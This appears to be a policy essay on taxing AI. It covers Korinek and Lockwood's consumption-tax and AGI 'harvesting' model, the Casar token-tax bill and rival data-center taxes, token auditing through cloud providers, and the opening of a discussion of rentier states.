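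Korinek and Lockwood do not recommend going that far, because a high consumption tax encourages people to buy on the black market, or to wash dishes by hand rather than buy a dishwasher that would save them time. Once these problems keep the consumption tax from rising further, they would also accept some tax on the normal return to capital if wealth is very unequal.

Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a flat consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent of the pre-tax price to replace every existing American tax. A flat tax on personal income would need a rate of about 31 percent.

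### The case for taxing rents

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents heavily, because a company would by definition do the same thing without earning them. Their candidates include unimproved land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits in AI. Separating rents from normal returns has limited benefit now, when capital receives only about a third of output, but the benefit would grow if capital's share rose.

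In theory, a cash-flow tax automatically exempts normal returns and taxes only the excess. If the rate is 50 percent, a company that builds a $10 billion data center deducts the full cost at once and saves $5 billion in tax. The government has in effect paid for half the data center, and it later takes half of what the data center earns. If those earnings provide only a normal return, the government's half is worth just what it put in, so it gains nothing on balance. If they provide more, it collects half of the excess.

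But the government must treat losses like gains. It would have to send a $5 billion check to an AI developer with no profits from which to deduct the $10 billion, which voters might find hard to accept. Korinek and Lockwood concede that this symmetry is difficult to implement, and that a high return may be a reward for risk. Their partial answer is that if a government cannot separate rents from normal returns and must tax both at one rate, the presence of rents raises the best rate, because the part of the tax that falls on rents does no harm. Such a government therefore has a reason to tax capital moderately rather than not at all.

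There may also be too little rent to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources. At that level, taxes on land and minerals could not replace the wage tax. Most of the money would have to come from monopoly profits, which competition between AI developers could eliminate.

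### Taxing AI systems that accumulate wealth

The later stage of Korinek and Lockwood's plan begins when AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do essentially any job, might run a company that spends its revenue on more data centers and power plants. Such a company would pay hardly any wages or dividends, so people would have little extra to spend and a consumption tax would miss most of the new wealth. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that today's corporate tax might miss it too, because a company that reinvests most of its surplus can report little taxable profit.

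This could happen without AI escaping human control, for example if a few people own the whole industry and already consume as much as they want. The same mathematics applies to AGI that a government or charity runs for the public.

In the model, a single AI entity owns all capital, *K*. Each year the capital turns into *AK*, which includes both new output and whatever capital has not worn out. The entity spends part of this on its own goals and keeps a fraction γ. The government takes a share τ of what is left and gives it to people, who have no other income:

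people's consumption this year = τ · γ*A* · *K*

capital next year = (1 − τ) · γ*A* · *K*

Korinek and Lockwood call this a capital income tax, but it applies to everything the entity has left after its own spending. A 4 percent rate is therefore closer to an annual wealth tax than to a 4 percent tax on profit.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting. If people take too much now, there is less capital to grow, and if they take too little, they wait a long time for the benefit. The best amount to take depends on β, the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, they discount the future by about 4 percent a year.

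Korinek and Lockwood measure people's well-being in each year by the logarithm of consumption, so a 10 percent increase is worth the same to rich and poor. Adding up all future years, the part of well-being that depends on the tax rate is:

ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β · ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

A higher tax raises the left-hand term, because people get a larger share every year. It lowers the right-hand term, because capital grows more slowly and the loss compounds. At the best rate, a small increase in the tax adds as much to one term as it subtracts from the other:

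(1 − β) / τ = β / (1 − τ), which gives τ = 1 − β

With β at 0.96, the best tax rate is 4 percent. The rate does not depend on the productivity of AI or the entity's own patience.

Suppose the AI entity starts with $100 billion, which turns into $125 billion within a year, and spends $5 billion on its own goals. That leaves $120 billion to tax. If it continues at this pace, people receive the following amounts:

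| Tax rate | First year | 10 years later | 20 years later | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1.2 billion | $6.7 billion | $38 billion | $6,600 billion |
| 4 percent | $4.8 billion | $20 billion | $81 billion | $5,700 billion |
| 20 percent | $24 billion | $16 billion | $11 billion | $3 billion |

A 20 percent tax takes more than the capital's growth, so the payments shrink. A 1 percent tax funds larger payments than a 4 percent tax only after about 45 years. With β at 0.96, people give consumption that far away only 16 percent of the weight they give consumption today, so the 4 percent tax is better for them. If they discounted the future by only 1 percent a year, the 1 percent tax would be best.

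The simple formula assumes logarithmic utility. If extra consumption loses its value faster than this implies as people get richer, they should take more now, because growth will make them rich later anyway. For one such case, with the same β and growth as in the table, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a best rate of about 11 percent. They consider such cases the most realistic, so the 4 percent in their introduction is better read as an illustration than as a recommendation.

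The model also assumes that the government can collect the tax and that the AI entity never responds by hiding its capital, moving it abroad or changing its spending.

### Verdicts on robot, compute and token taxes

Korinek and Lockwood judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on a service people consume or on equipment used to produce something else.

| Tax | What it falls on | When they favor it | Their condition |
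|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | AI services sold to consumers | While AI replaces workers | Make it part of existing consumption taxes |
| Token tax | Text and images that AI generates | While AI replaces workers | Exempt businesses |
| Robot services tax | Services such as robotic cleaning | While AI replaces workers | Charge it when the customer gets the service |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly once AGI dominates the economy | Tax only robots that AGI systems own |
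| Compute tax | Computing power or hardware | Mainly once AGI dominates the economy | Tax AGI systems, exempt AI development |

The same AI model can be a final service for someone planning a holiday and an input for a drug company screening molecules. A tax on the input raises the price of the drug, and any sales tax on the drug then applies to the higher price. The company might also choose a slower method just to avoid the tax. A value added tax prevents both problems by letting businesses reclaim the tax they paid on inputs.

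Robots and computing hardware are inputs to production almost by definition, and Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. In their technical paper, they are less categorical and allow robot and compute taxes as a fallback if governments cannot raise enough from consumption. They also cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that taxing machines that replace workers could steer companies toward technology that helps workers. That benefit fades once labor has lost most of its value.

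Other economists disagree about whether to tax AI early. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), also by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, concludes that a tax on AI becomes optimal once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) simulates the American economy and finds that the best robot tax is zero in its baseline case and the best tax on capital income is small. The two results concern different workers, though, because automation in the second paper displaces unskilled workers.

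In their survey of proposals, Growiec and colleagues rank a token tax as the least effective way to reduce inequality. Software is easy to copy, so they expect most income eventually to go to the owners of scarce chips and robots. They would tax that hardware, or the capital income from it, and share out the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood would do much the same once AGI dominates, so the two groups disagree mainly about the years before then. The survey's model leaves out how people's saving responds to taxes, so it offers little evidence about the harm that most worries Korinek and Lockwood in those years.

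AI developers would benefit if governments followed the advice not to tax computing power. Korinek disclosed an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and said the company had no input into the analysis or right to review it. Anthropic has since announced that Korinek is joining its Economic Research team, on leave from the University of Virginia. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the hire in March, two months after the paper came out. The advice follows from theorems of the 1970s, and Korinek and Lockwood also favor heavy taxes on monopoly profits, which developers would presumably dislike.

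### Would the poor pay more?

Critics often call consumption taxes regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Suppose one person earns $40,000 and spends all of it, while another earns $1 million and spends $400,000. A 25 percent tax added to pre-tax prices takes a fifth of what each person spends. The first person pays $8,000, or 20 percent of income, and the second pays $80,000, or 8 percent.

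Korinek and Lockwood reply that a tax should be judged as part of the whole system, including how the government spends the money. The tax in this example raises $152,000. If the government shares it equally, everyone gets $15,200 and each of the nine gains $7,200 on balance. But that leaves nothing for hospitals, courts or regulators. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't capture this trade-off because, as Bastani and colleagues note, the government in the model spends its revenue on transfers to households. If the government keeps half the revenue for public services, each of the nine loses $400 on balance, or 1 percent of income, and the millionaire loses about 7 percent. The system is still progressive, but much less generous to the poor.

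A government can also make the tax itself progressive. People would report their income, subtract what they saved, and pay tax on the rest, at a rate that rises with the amount they spent. The millionaire would owe tax on $400,000, at a higher rate than the others.

Neither version taxes money that its owner never spends. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that after full automation, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Ownership of the assets most likely to gain is already very concentrated, and 42 percent of Americans own no stocks. Korinek and Lockwood can answer that unspent wealth buys its owner no extra comfort and pays for investment that benefits others. That answer is good if the concern is living standards but much weaker if the concern is power, because a fortune gives its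 owner influence over politicians even if it is never spent on consumption.

### The NBER comment

The economist Matthew Weinzierl commented on an earlier draft for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which is publishing the paper in a book. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) considers the proposed changes less radical than they look, because most rich countries already have a value added tax and the American income tax exempts so much saving that it resembles a consumption tax for most households. Korinek and Lockwood largely accept this. They have added a passage on how well existing tax systems are placed for the transition, and they thank Weinzierl for it.

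Weinzierl also defends taxes on capital. Nearly every country taxes dividends and corporate profits despite the theory against it, perhaps because people would not accept an economic system that left owners untaxed. If AI makes its owners vastly richer, public acceptance of the system could be worth far more than the investment lost to the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this benefit, so it may understate the case for taxing capital early.

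Weinzierl doubts that spending the revenue on equal payments to everyone would help people cope with losing their work, and prefers subsidies for jobs that give life meaning. Korinek and Lockwood respond that subsidizing work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to work, such as social ties or political stability. Weinzierl would presumably say that work does have such benefits.

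Weinzierl's comment is most damaging to the harvesting model. Weinzierl asks why AI systems would let anyone tax them if they are beyond human control. Korinek and Lockwood can point to corporate taxes, which already apply to non-human legal entities, and to the version of their scenario in which a few people own the AI. But corporate taxes work because courts can seize a company's assets. A government that could not control an AI system could not collect 4 percent of its capital either, so the plan's later stage depends on successful oversight and cannot replace it.

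### How many taxpayers the plan leaves

Korinek and Lockwood do not discuss how their taxes would affect a government's willingness to regulate AI developers, but we can infer a good deal from which businesses would send in the money. Supermarkets, garages, restaurants and online shops all send the government revenue from a broad consumption tax. If one of them leaves the country, its customers buy elsewhere and the government still collects the tax. No AI developer could threaten much of this revenue. Countries that import AI could also charge the tax on what their residents buy from foreign developers.

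The number of taxpayers is somewhat misleading, though. In an economy with little paid work, many people would live on government payments. Someone who receives $20,000 and spends it all pays $4,000 of it back under a 25 percent consumption tax, which gives the government no new money. Once wages are gone, net revenue has to come from people who own capital. They would still far outnumber AI developers, but if ownership became very concentrated, a few rich families could significantly reduce revenue by moving abroad.

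A token tax on chatbots would make governments more dependent on AI developers than a general consumption tax would. Korinek and Lockwood classify the token tax as a tax on consumption, and customers might bear most of it, but a handful of developers would send in all the money.

Taxes on rents also vary in how much leverage they give the people who pay them. Landowners cannot move their land abroad, so a land tax gives them little. An AI developer may be able to move its models and patents to a country with lower taxes and keep its monopoly profit. If it can, the claim that taxing rents changes nobody's behavior is wrong. A government that relied on taxing those profits would also have a reason to protect the monopoly from competition.

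Dependence is greatest in the harvesting model, where one AI entity pays all the tax and people live entirely on the proceeds. The government takes 4 percent of the taxable capital and leaves the rest in place so that later payments will be larger. Anything that slows the entity's growth therefore costs the public money. In the numerical example, a safety rule that stopped growth for one year would reduce every later payment by about 13 percent. Officials would hesitate to impose such a rule even without lobbying, although they would also want to prevent an accident that destroyed the capital.

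Taxing consumption before AI systems offers some protection. A government would have a broad source of revenue first, and could hire specialists and acquire legal powers before it came to depend on AI systems for revenue. The United States, which hosts many of the leading AI developers, is poorly placed to do this because it has no national value added tax.

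## Taxes on computing power and AI use: the Casar bill and its rivals

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI use only as a form of consumption and would exempt businesses. The members of Congress who proposed AI taxes in 2026 mostly want to tax AI developers and data centers directly. They care most about the AI that businesses buy, because it could replace workers. At the rates proposed so far, these taxes could raise enough to pay for AI oversight but far too little to replace taxes on wages.

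Legislators have many other designs to choose from. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, lists the options without recommending any one of them.

| Group | Options | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax |
| Chips | 2 | Data center operators, chip importers and exporters | Tariff on AI chips |
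| Data | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Tax on surveillance data |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and the businesses that use AI | Token tax |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Layoff tax |
| General reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | Value added tax |

The first four groups, 25 of the 34 options, draw mainly on the AI industry, its suppliers and its business customers. One reason to start there, according to Ramzanali, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Part of that $75 billion is only delayed tax, because a company that deducts the whole cost of a data center now cannot deduct it later.

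### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 6, 2026. An employer who replaces a worker with software stops paying payroll tax for that worker, and Casar regards the saving as a tax break for automation. The bill would offset some of that saving and spend the proceeds on jobs.

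According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill's text, the tax would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other products run. Each year such a company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens its models process;
- 3 percent of what it charges for AI services, plus certain transactions with affiliated companies.

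Casar explained the double calculation in an interview with DealBook, a New York Times newsletter, that appears in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). He said the tax on revenue would still apply if a company redefined the token to owe less.

When a developer charges the full market price for every token, the revenue calculation always gives the larger amount. The token calculation gives the larger amount only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the developer earns from them, for example because it offers a free chatbot. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from AI services while its models process tokens worth $20 billion, half of them for people who pay nothing. The tax would be $300 million based on revenue and $400 million based on tokens, so the developer would owe $400 million.

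Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different rule because the developer may sell nothing. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that the company running such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That condition will be hard to prove. A company that installs a model and then hires nobody for two years has reduced its workforce costs, but it can attribute the freeze to weak sales.

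The rates of 2 and 3 percent apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they rise with unemployment above that. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which counts people looking for work and people who have given up looking because they believe there are no jobs for them. Because U-4 does not distinguish between causes of unemployment, an ordinary recession would raise the tax on AI just as developers' customers were cutting their spending, and the Treasury could suspend it only in an extraordinary national emergency. AI could also hurt workers without raising U-4, by lowering their pay or moving them into part-time jobs. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to measure such effects, but they would not affect the tax rate.

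All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Casar took the idea from the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The new agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a human would have to do the main duties. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to job training. The bill sets aside no money for an agency that oversees AI developers.

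The bill has made little progress. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. It had four sponsors by late August, all Democrats, and PRIA lists no roll-call votes on it. Unless it becomes law first, it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

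### Five things a government could measure

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, an op-ed from May, Casar (2026) initially suggested a broader tax that would measure the computing power used to train and run models as well as the number of tokens. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a flat charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models.

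Two senators would tax data centers. Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, proposes a tax on the energy they use, with larger data centers paying more, but gives no rate. Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centers' gross receipts, their total income before costs. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, details his plan and suggests a "low single-digit rate".

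| Tax on | Who probably bears it | How to avoid it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer's investors at first, later its customers | Train the model abroad | Large training runs |
| Tokens, at a flat charge | Customers, above all those who use cheap models | Run an open-weight model in-house, or count fewer tokens | Heavy use of cheap models |
| AI revenue | Customers where competition keeps margins thin, otherwise partly the developer's owners | Sell AI bundled with other products | Charging for AI separately |
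| Data-center energy | Everyone who uses the data centers, for AI or not | Build abroad, or keep each site small | Using electricity |
| Data-center receipts | The same people, and partly the operators' owners | Build abroad, or charge affiliates too little | Building and renting out data centers |

A tax on training compute comes due before the model has earned anything. If a developer spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model and the rate is 5 percent, it owes $50 million even if the model turns out to be useless. Training is also easy to move, since a developer can train a model in one country and copy the finished files to servers in another. Governments do have some practice in measuring training compute. Both the EU's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden used it to identify powerful models (Irwin, Wu and Barez, *Position*, 2026).

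A compute tax could also cover running models, but Irwin and colleagues object that it would shrink as models became more efficient. If a developer halves the computing power its model needs to write a website's code, the tax halves too, although the model replaces just as much human work. A token tax would stay the same if the model still needed the same number of tokens.

A flat charge per token raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. If a simple model costs 25 cents per million tokens, a charge of 50 cents triples its price. On a model that costs $25 per million, the same charge adds 2 percent. But if AI became very cheap, a flat charge would lose much less revenue than a percentage tax. In the earlier example of AI that replaces a lawyer, competition lowered the system's price from $100,000 a year to $5,000. The yield of a 3 percent revenue tax would fall from $3,000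 to $150. A flat charge would raise as much as before, because the system would still process the same number of tokens. Price and Suresh expect the government to lose the most revenue from its existing taxes when AI is cheap.

Companies could avoid a revenue tax by bundling AI with other products. If an office software suite costs $30 a month and its maker attributes $2 of that to AI, a 3 percent tax on AI revenue brings in 6 cents. Casar's token calculation would limit this, because the tax office could value the tokens the suite uses, whatever the maker said they cost.

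A bill by Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, sets a rate for an energy tax like the one Warren suggested. It would charge data centers with a capacity above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. If it buys power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would raise its electricity bill by an eighth. Electricity meters don't show whether the electricity was used for AI, so people who stream films or bank online would bear part of the tax.

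Wyden's receipts tax has a similar problem. It also has no receipts to tax when a company runs its AI in its own data centers, because the company pays itself nothing. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would therefore estimate the minimum that a large operator's data center should take in, using part of the cost of its assets, its yearly expenses and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on the greater of this minimum and its actual receipts.

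The proposal leaves the percentages open. If a data center cost $10 billion and the formula counted a fifth of that each year, adding $1 billion in yearly expenses would give $3 billion, and a 20 percent markup would bring the minimum taxable amount to $3.6 billion. At a 2 percent rate, the operator would owe at least $72 million a year. The minimum might apply to companies with more than $25 billion in data center assets, and to data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year. Small local operators that do not sell to the largest cloud companies would be exempt from the tax altogether.

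### What the taxes would raise

Federal revenue is about $5 trillion a year, and every one of these taxes looks tiny beside it.

| Tax | Rough calculation | Yearly revenue | Percent of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban's token charge | 50 cents per million on one quadrillion tokens | $500 million | 0.01 |
| Amodei's revenue tax | 3 percent of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.03 |
| Salinas's energy tax | 1 cent on 176 billion kilowatt-hours | $1.76 billion | 0.04 |
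| Wyden's receipts tax | 2 percent of $140 billion | $2.8 billion | 0.06 |

The $50 billion is OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2026, so a tax on every developer would raise more. A quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) is just a round number. The energy row uses Salinas's projection, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The last row covers only data centers built in a single year. The largest cloud companies were set to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff. To recover that over five years, they would need to take in $140 billion a year, not counting running costs. All four figures could be several times too low. But even if Amodei's tax covered ten companies the size of OpenAI, it would raise only 0.3 percent of federal revenue.

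If the government had lost a lot of wage tax, the AI industry would presumably be much larger than it is today. American workers earn roughly $17 trillion a year. If AI took over a tenth of their work and developers collected the full $1.7 trillion that employers used to pay, a 3 percent tax would raise $51 billion, or about 1 percent of today's federal revenue. By the rough calculation from RAND's premises, the government would have lost about 4 percent of its revenue, or close to $190 billion, even after taxing the extra profit. The tax rate would have to be about 11 percent to replace that revenue, and higher if competition reduced what developers could charge.

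Casar's jobs program faces the same shortfall. If each job costs $60,000 a year, $1.5 billion pays for 25,000 jobs. A rise of one percentage point in the unemployment rate puts about 1.7 million Americans out of work, and hiring them all would cost about $100 billion a year, twice OpenAI's annualized revenue. The computer scientist Serena Booth, whom Rep. Greg Casar's office quotes in support of the bill, replies that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace many workers, and that the country will need the money if it does. That is a fair reason to have the tax ready, but the rates would still have to rise far above 3 percent to pay for the program Casar describes.

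Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would borrow to cover the slow start. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes his bill, which would seed a fund for workers with $30 billion from the Treasury. The fund would repay the money from taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. At $1.5 billion a year, a tax on AI use alone would take 20 years to repay the Treasury, leaving the fund nothing to spend in the meantime.

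Overseeing AI developers costs much less than replacing wages. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would, on a quadrillion tokens, cover the $500 million payroll of the hypothetical agency with a thousand specialists. Congress could set aside a small part of an AI tax for the agency, whose budget would then grow with AI use. But the budget would shrink if a safety rule reduced that use, which would give the agency a reason to go easy on developers.

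A tax that brings in 0.03 percent of federal revenue would not make the Treasury dependent on AI developers, but a dedicated fund could still create some dependence. Cities, schools and unions that used Casar's grants to employ people would lose those jobs if AI revenue fell. A developer threatened with a costly rule could point this out to the members of Congress who represent those places.

### Can one tax slow AI and raise money?

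Casar wants the tax to delay layoffs as well as pay for jobs, and has called slower AI adoption "a feature as much as a bug". The Tax Policy Center objects that a tax cannot both slow adoption and raise much money, because people who stop using AI also stop paying the tax.

The earlier example of an employer who can replace a worker costing $100,000 with a $40,000 AI service illustrates the conflict. A 3 percent tax adds $1,200 to the price of the service, so the employer still saves $58,800 by replacing the worker. The tax raises money but doesn't change the employer's decision. For the worker and the service to cost the same, the tax would have to reach $60,000, or 150 percent of the service's price. At any higher rate, the employer would keep the worker and pay no AI tax.

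Real employers differ in how much AI would save them, so a moderate tax would preserve the jobs that AI can do only slightly more cheaply than people and raise revenue from the rest. The Tax Policy Center's objection also omits the wage taxes that the government keeps when an employer decides against AI, which are $35,100 a year in the example. A tax that collected nothing could therefore still help the budget, although the country would give up the $60,000 a year that the AI service would have saved.

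At 2 or 3 percent, Casar's tax would do very little to slow AI. Leddy quotes a similar judgment from Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, who expect a tax specifically on AI to accomplish much less than its supporters hope. They would reform capital taxes in general, since they expect most of the gains from AI to go to capital.

Many economists share Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing inputs, and would rather tax companies' profits than the AI they buy. Casar replied in the MATR interview that profits might have nothing to do with AI, whereas the proposed tax would grow with AI use and unemployment. In the op-ed, Casar added that the tax would work even if employers fired people before AI companies had made any profit. This reply is strong for AI developers, since the leading ones are still losing money. It is weaker for companies that replace workers with AI, because their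 savings appear as profit right away unless competition forces them to lower their prices, and a higher corporate tax would capture part of that profit.

Other critics think it is too early for such taxes. ITIF argues that the labor share has moved too slowly to justify a new tax system. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, told Roll Call that the most dire predictions about jobs had not come true. Muresianu would stick to reforms that make sense with or without AI. Casar would rather prepare for a crisis that never comes than risk being unprepared. The bill's rates start low, so the tax would do fairly little harm if no crisis came. Having a tax in place would also spare Congress from designing one during a crisis, when the developers would be richer and could spend more on lobbying.

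### Moving the computing abroad

In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warns that if the government taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere". Whether it does depends on what the government taxes. A developer can escape an American tax on data-center energy by running its servers in Canada, and its users would hardly notice. Moving the servers doesn't avoid a tax on sales to American customers, because the customers are still in the United States. This is Irwin and colleagues' main argument for taxing tokens where people use them.

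Countries that import AI might not dare to collect such a tax, though. When European governments introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs because most of the companies taxed were American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the EU did when it passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. This would help the EU more than a small country outside any large bloc.

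Wyden's plan would be easier to avoid by moving abroad than a tax on sales, because it covers only data centers in the United States. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff leave foreign data centers that serve Americans for further consideration. For data centers in space, however, they would require American customers to withhold tax from their payments if the owner claimed that the data center was outside the United States. The same method would presumably work for a data center in another country, such as Canada.

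The plan would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of new data centers in the first year. The Tax Foundation, whose comments Leddy summarizes, warns that this could push investment overseas. If the owner of the $10 billion data center from the earlier example had to spread the deduction equally over five years, the delay would cost about $290 million, assuming a corporate tax rate of 21 percent and an interest rate of 8 percent. Five years of the 2 percent receipts tax would cost another $360 million, bringing the total to roughly 6.5 percent of the construction cost. Some companies would move overseas to avoid that, but many would probably pay it to get cheap electricity or a quick permit.

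Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warns that data centers could move abroad and take jobs and tax revenue with them. But Lincicome was writing about efforts to block data centers, a much harsher measure than a tax of a few percent. In the same commentary, Lincicome recommended ending the industry's subsidies and predicted that companies would build the data centers without them. If that is right, companies can absorb some extra cost without leaving, and a small tax would affect them much as losing an equal subsidy would.

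Casar has also faced the argument that an AI tax would help China. He told DealBook that a country with mass unemployment would not be leading the world. His response is about priorities and doesn't address how much a tax would slow American developers. A tax of 3 percent of revenue would probably have a small effect, but critics would have a much stronger case against the rates needed to replace lost wages.

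### Collecting the tax through cloud providers

Only the developer knows exactly how many tokens its models have processed. Many models produce hidden reasoning tokens, which an outsider cannot count from the answer. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that cloud providers, which rent computing power to developers, check the token counts. Cloud providers already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training models or running them. They would also record tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government. At a tax rate of 10 percent, a developer that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

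When a cloud provider doubts a developer's figures, the audit goes through up to three stages:

1. In a black-box audit, the cloud provider compares the developer's token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a norm tax, which assumes that its model uses as many tokens as the average model of its type. If the average is 2,000 tokens per answer and the developer reports 800, it pays for 2,000.
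3. If the norm tax fails too, the developer has to give outside auditors enough information about how its model generates text to confirm the count. This is a white-box audit.

Irwin and colleagues borrow the norm tax from Norway's treatment of oil companies. Each language could also have its own norm, which would help because the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another. But a norm overcharges a developer whose model really does give short answers, and the tax office would have to update it whenever models changed.

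In a table in their paper, Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax highly for auditability, but they concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages. A dishonest developer could divide the same text into fewer tokens, secretly swap in a cheaper model, or leave out hidden reasoning. For now the scheme would have to rely on white-box audits, which developers are likely to fight hardest because they expose trade secrets.

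The cloud provider may not be a neutral auditor either. Google, for example, develops models and runs them in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that does both, which would then be auditing itself.

The government may not need most of these measures for paid use, because the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill and tax offices have long audited bills. If a developer inflates its token count to overcharge customers and deflates it for the tax office, an auditor can compare the two sets of figures. Token audits matter mainly where there is no bill, as with free chatbots and a developer's own use of its models.

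Companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware pose a bigger problem, because no cloud provider can see what they do. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but both still need research. Until these are ready, each tax increase would give large companies another reason to run models on their own hardware.

The plan also contradicts itself. Irwin and colleagues justify the tax partly as a way to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. But they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting AI that one business sells to another, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay nothing extra. Casar's bill has no such general exemption for business use, which makes it better suited to protecting jobs but worse for anyone who wants to avoid taxing inputs.

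### What regulators could learn from the records

A government that collected a token tax would know how heavily people used each developer's models and how fast that use was growing, information that regulators now get mostly from the developers themselves. If the tax also covered a developer's own use, a sudden jump in that use could be an early sign that the developer had handed much of its research over to AI. Cloud records that separate training from everyday use could reveal a large, unannounced training run, and a chip registry would show who had enough hardware to attempt one.

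Token counts would not help regulators judge whether a model is dangerous. A tax return would show the same count for a million tokens of gardening advice as for a million tokens of help with a cyberattack, so regulators would still have to test the models. White-box audits would come closer to such testing, because they give outsiders some access to a model's workings, but an auditor who only has to confirm a token count has no reason to look for dangerous abilities. The audits would also need people with much the same skills as safety testers, so the tax office might compete with the safety agency for staff.

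The US tax code also generally bars the Internal Revenue Service from sharing a company's tax information with other agencies unless Congress has made an exception. A bill intended to use tax data to help AI regulators would have to include one.

Taxing reported token use could also make the reports less reliable, because developers would have a reason to report fewer tokens and to move work to places where tokens aren't counted. Congress could instead require developers to report their token use and large training runs to a regulator without taxing either. Developers would then have less reason to underreport, though they might still want to hide the figures from competitors.

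## Oil states: whether governments that do not need citizens' taxes answer to them less

If AI took over most paid work, taxes on AI developers' profits might replace much of the revenue from wages, and officials might then have less reason to listen to citizens who no longer fund them. Oversight could suffer too, because voters can push officials to impose costs on a rich industry only if those officials have to answer to them. An AI tax of 2 or 3 percent would not make a government depend on AI developers in this way. Some governments have relied largely on oil money for decades, and political scientists have long argued about how it affected their politics.

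### The rentier state

A rentier state gets its income mainly from economic rents, usually from oil, rather than from taxing its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the term's modern meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, whose 1970 study of Iran used it to describe a state that receives large rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani published an influential book on the idea in 1987. Beblawi added the conditions that the money goes directly to the government and that only a few people produce it while everyone else distributes or spends it. Oil meets both conditions, but coffee doesn't, because growing it takes many workers and the export income goes to farmers and traders first.

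The theory's best-known claim is that citizens demand less of their government when taxes are low. In early modern England and France, people began to demand a say in government when rulers tried to tax them. A ruler who sells oil can leave people's incomes untaxed, and people who pay no tax are less likely to ask how the government spends its money.

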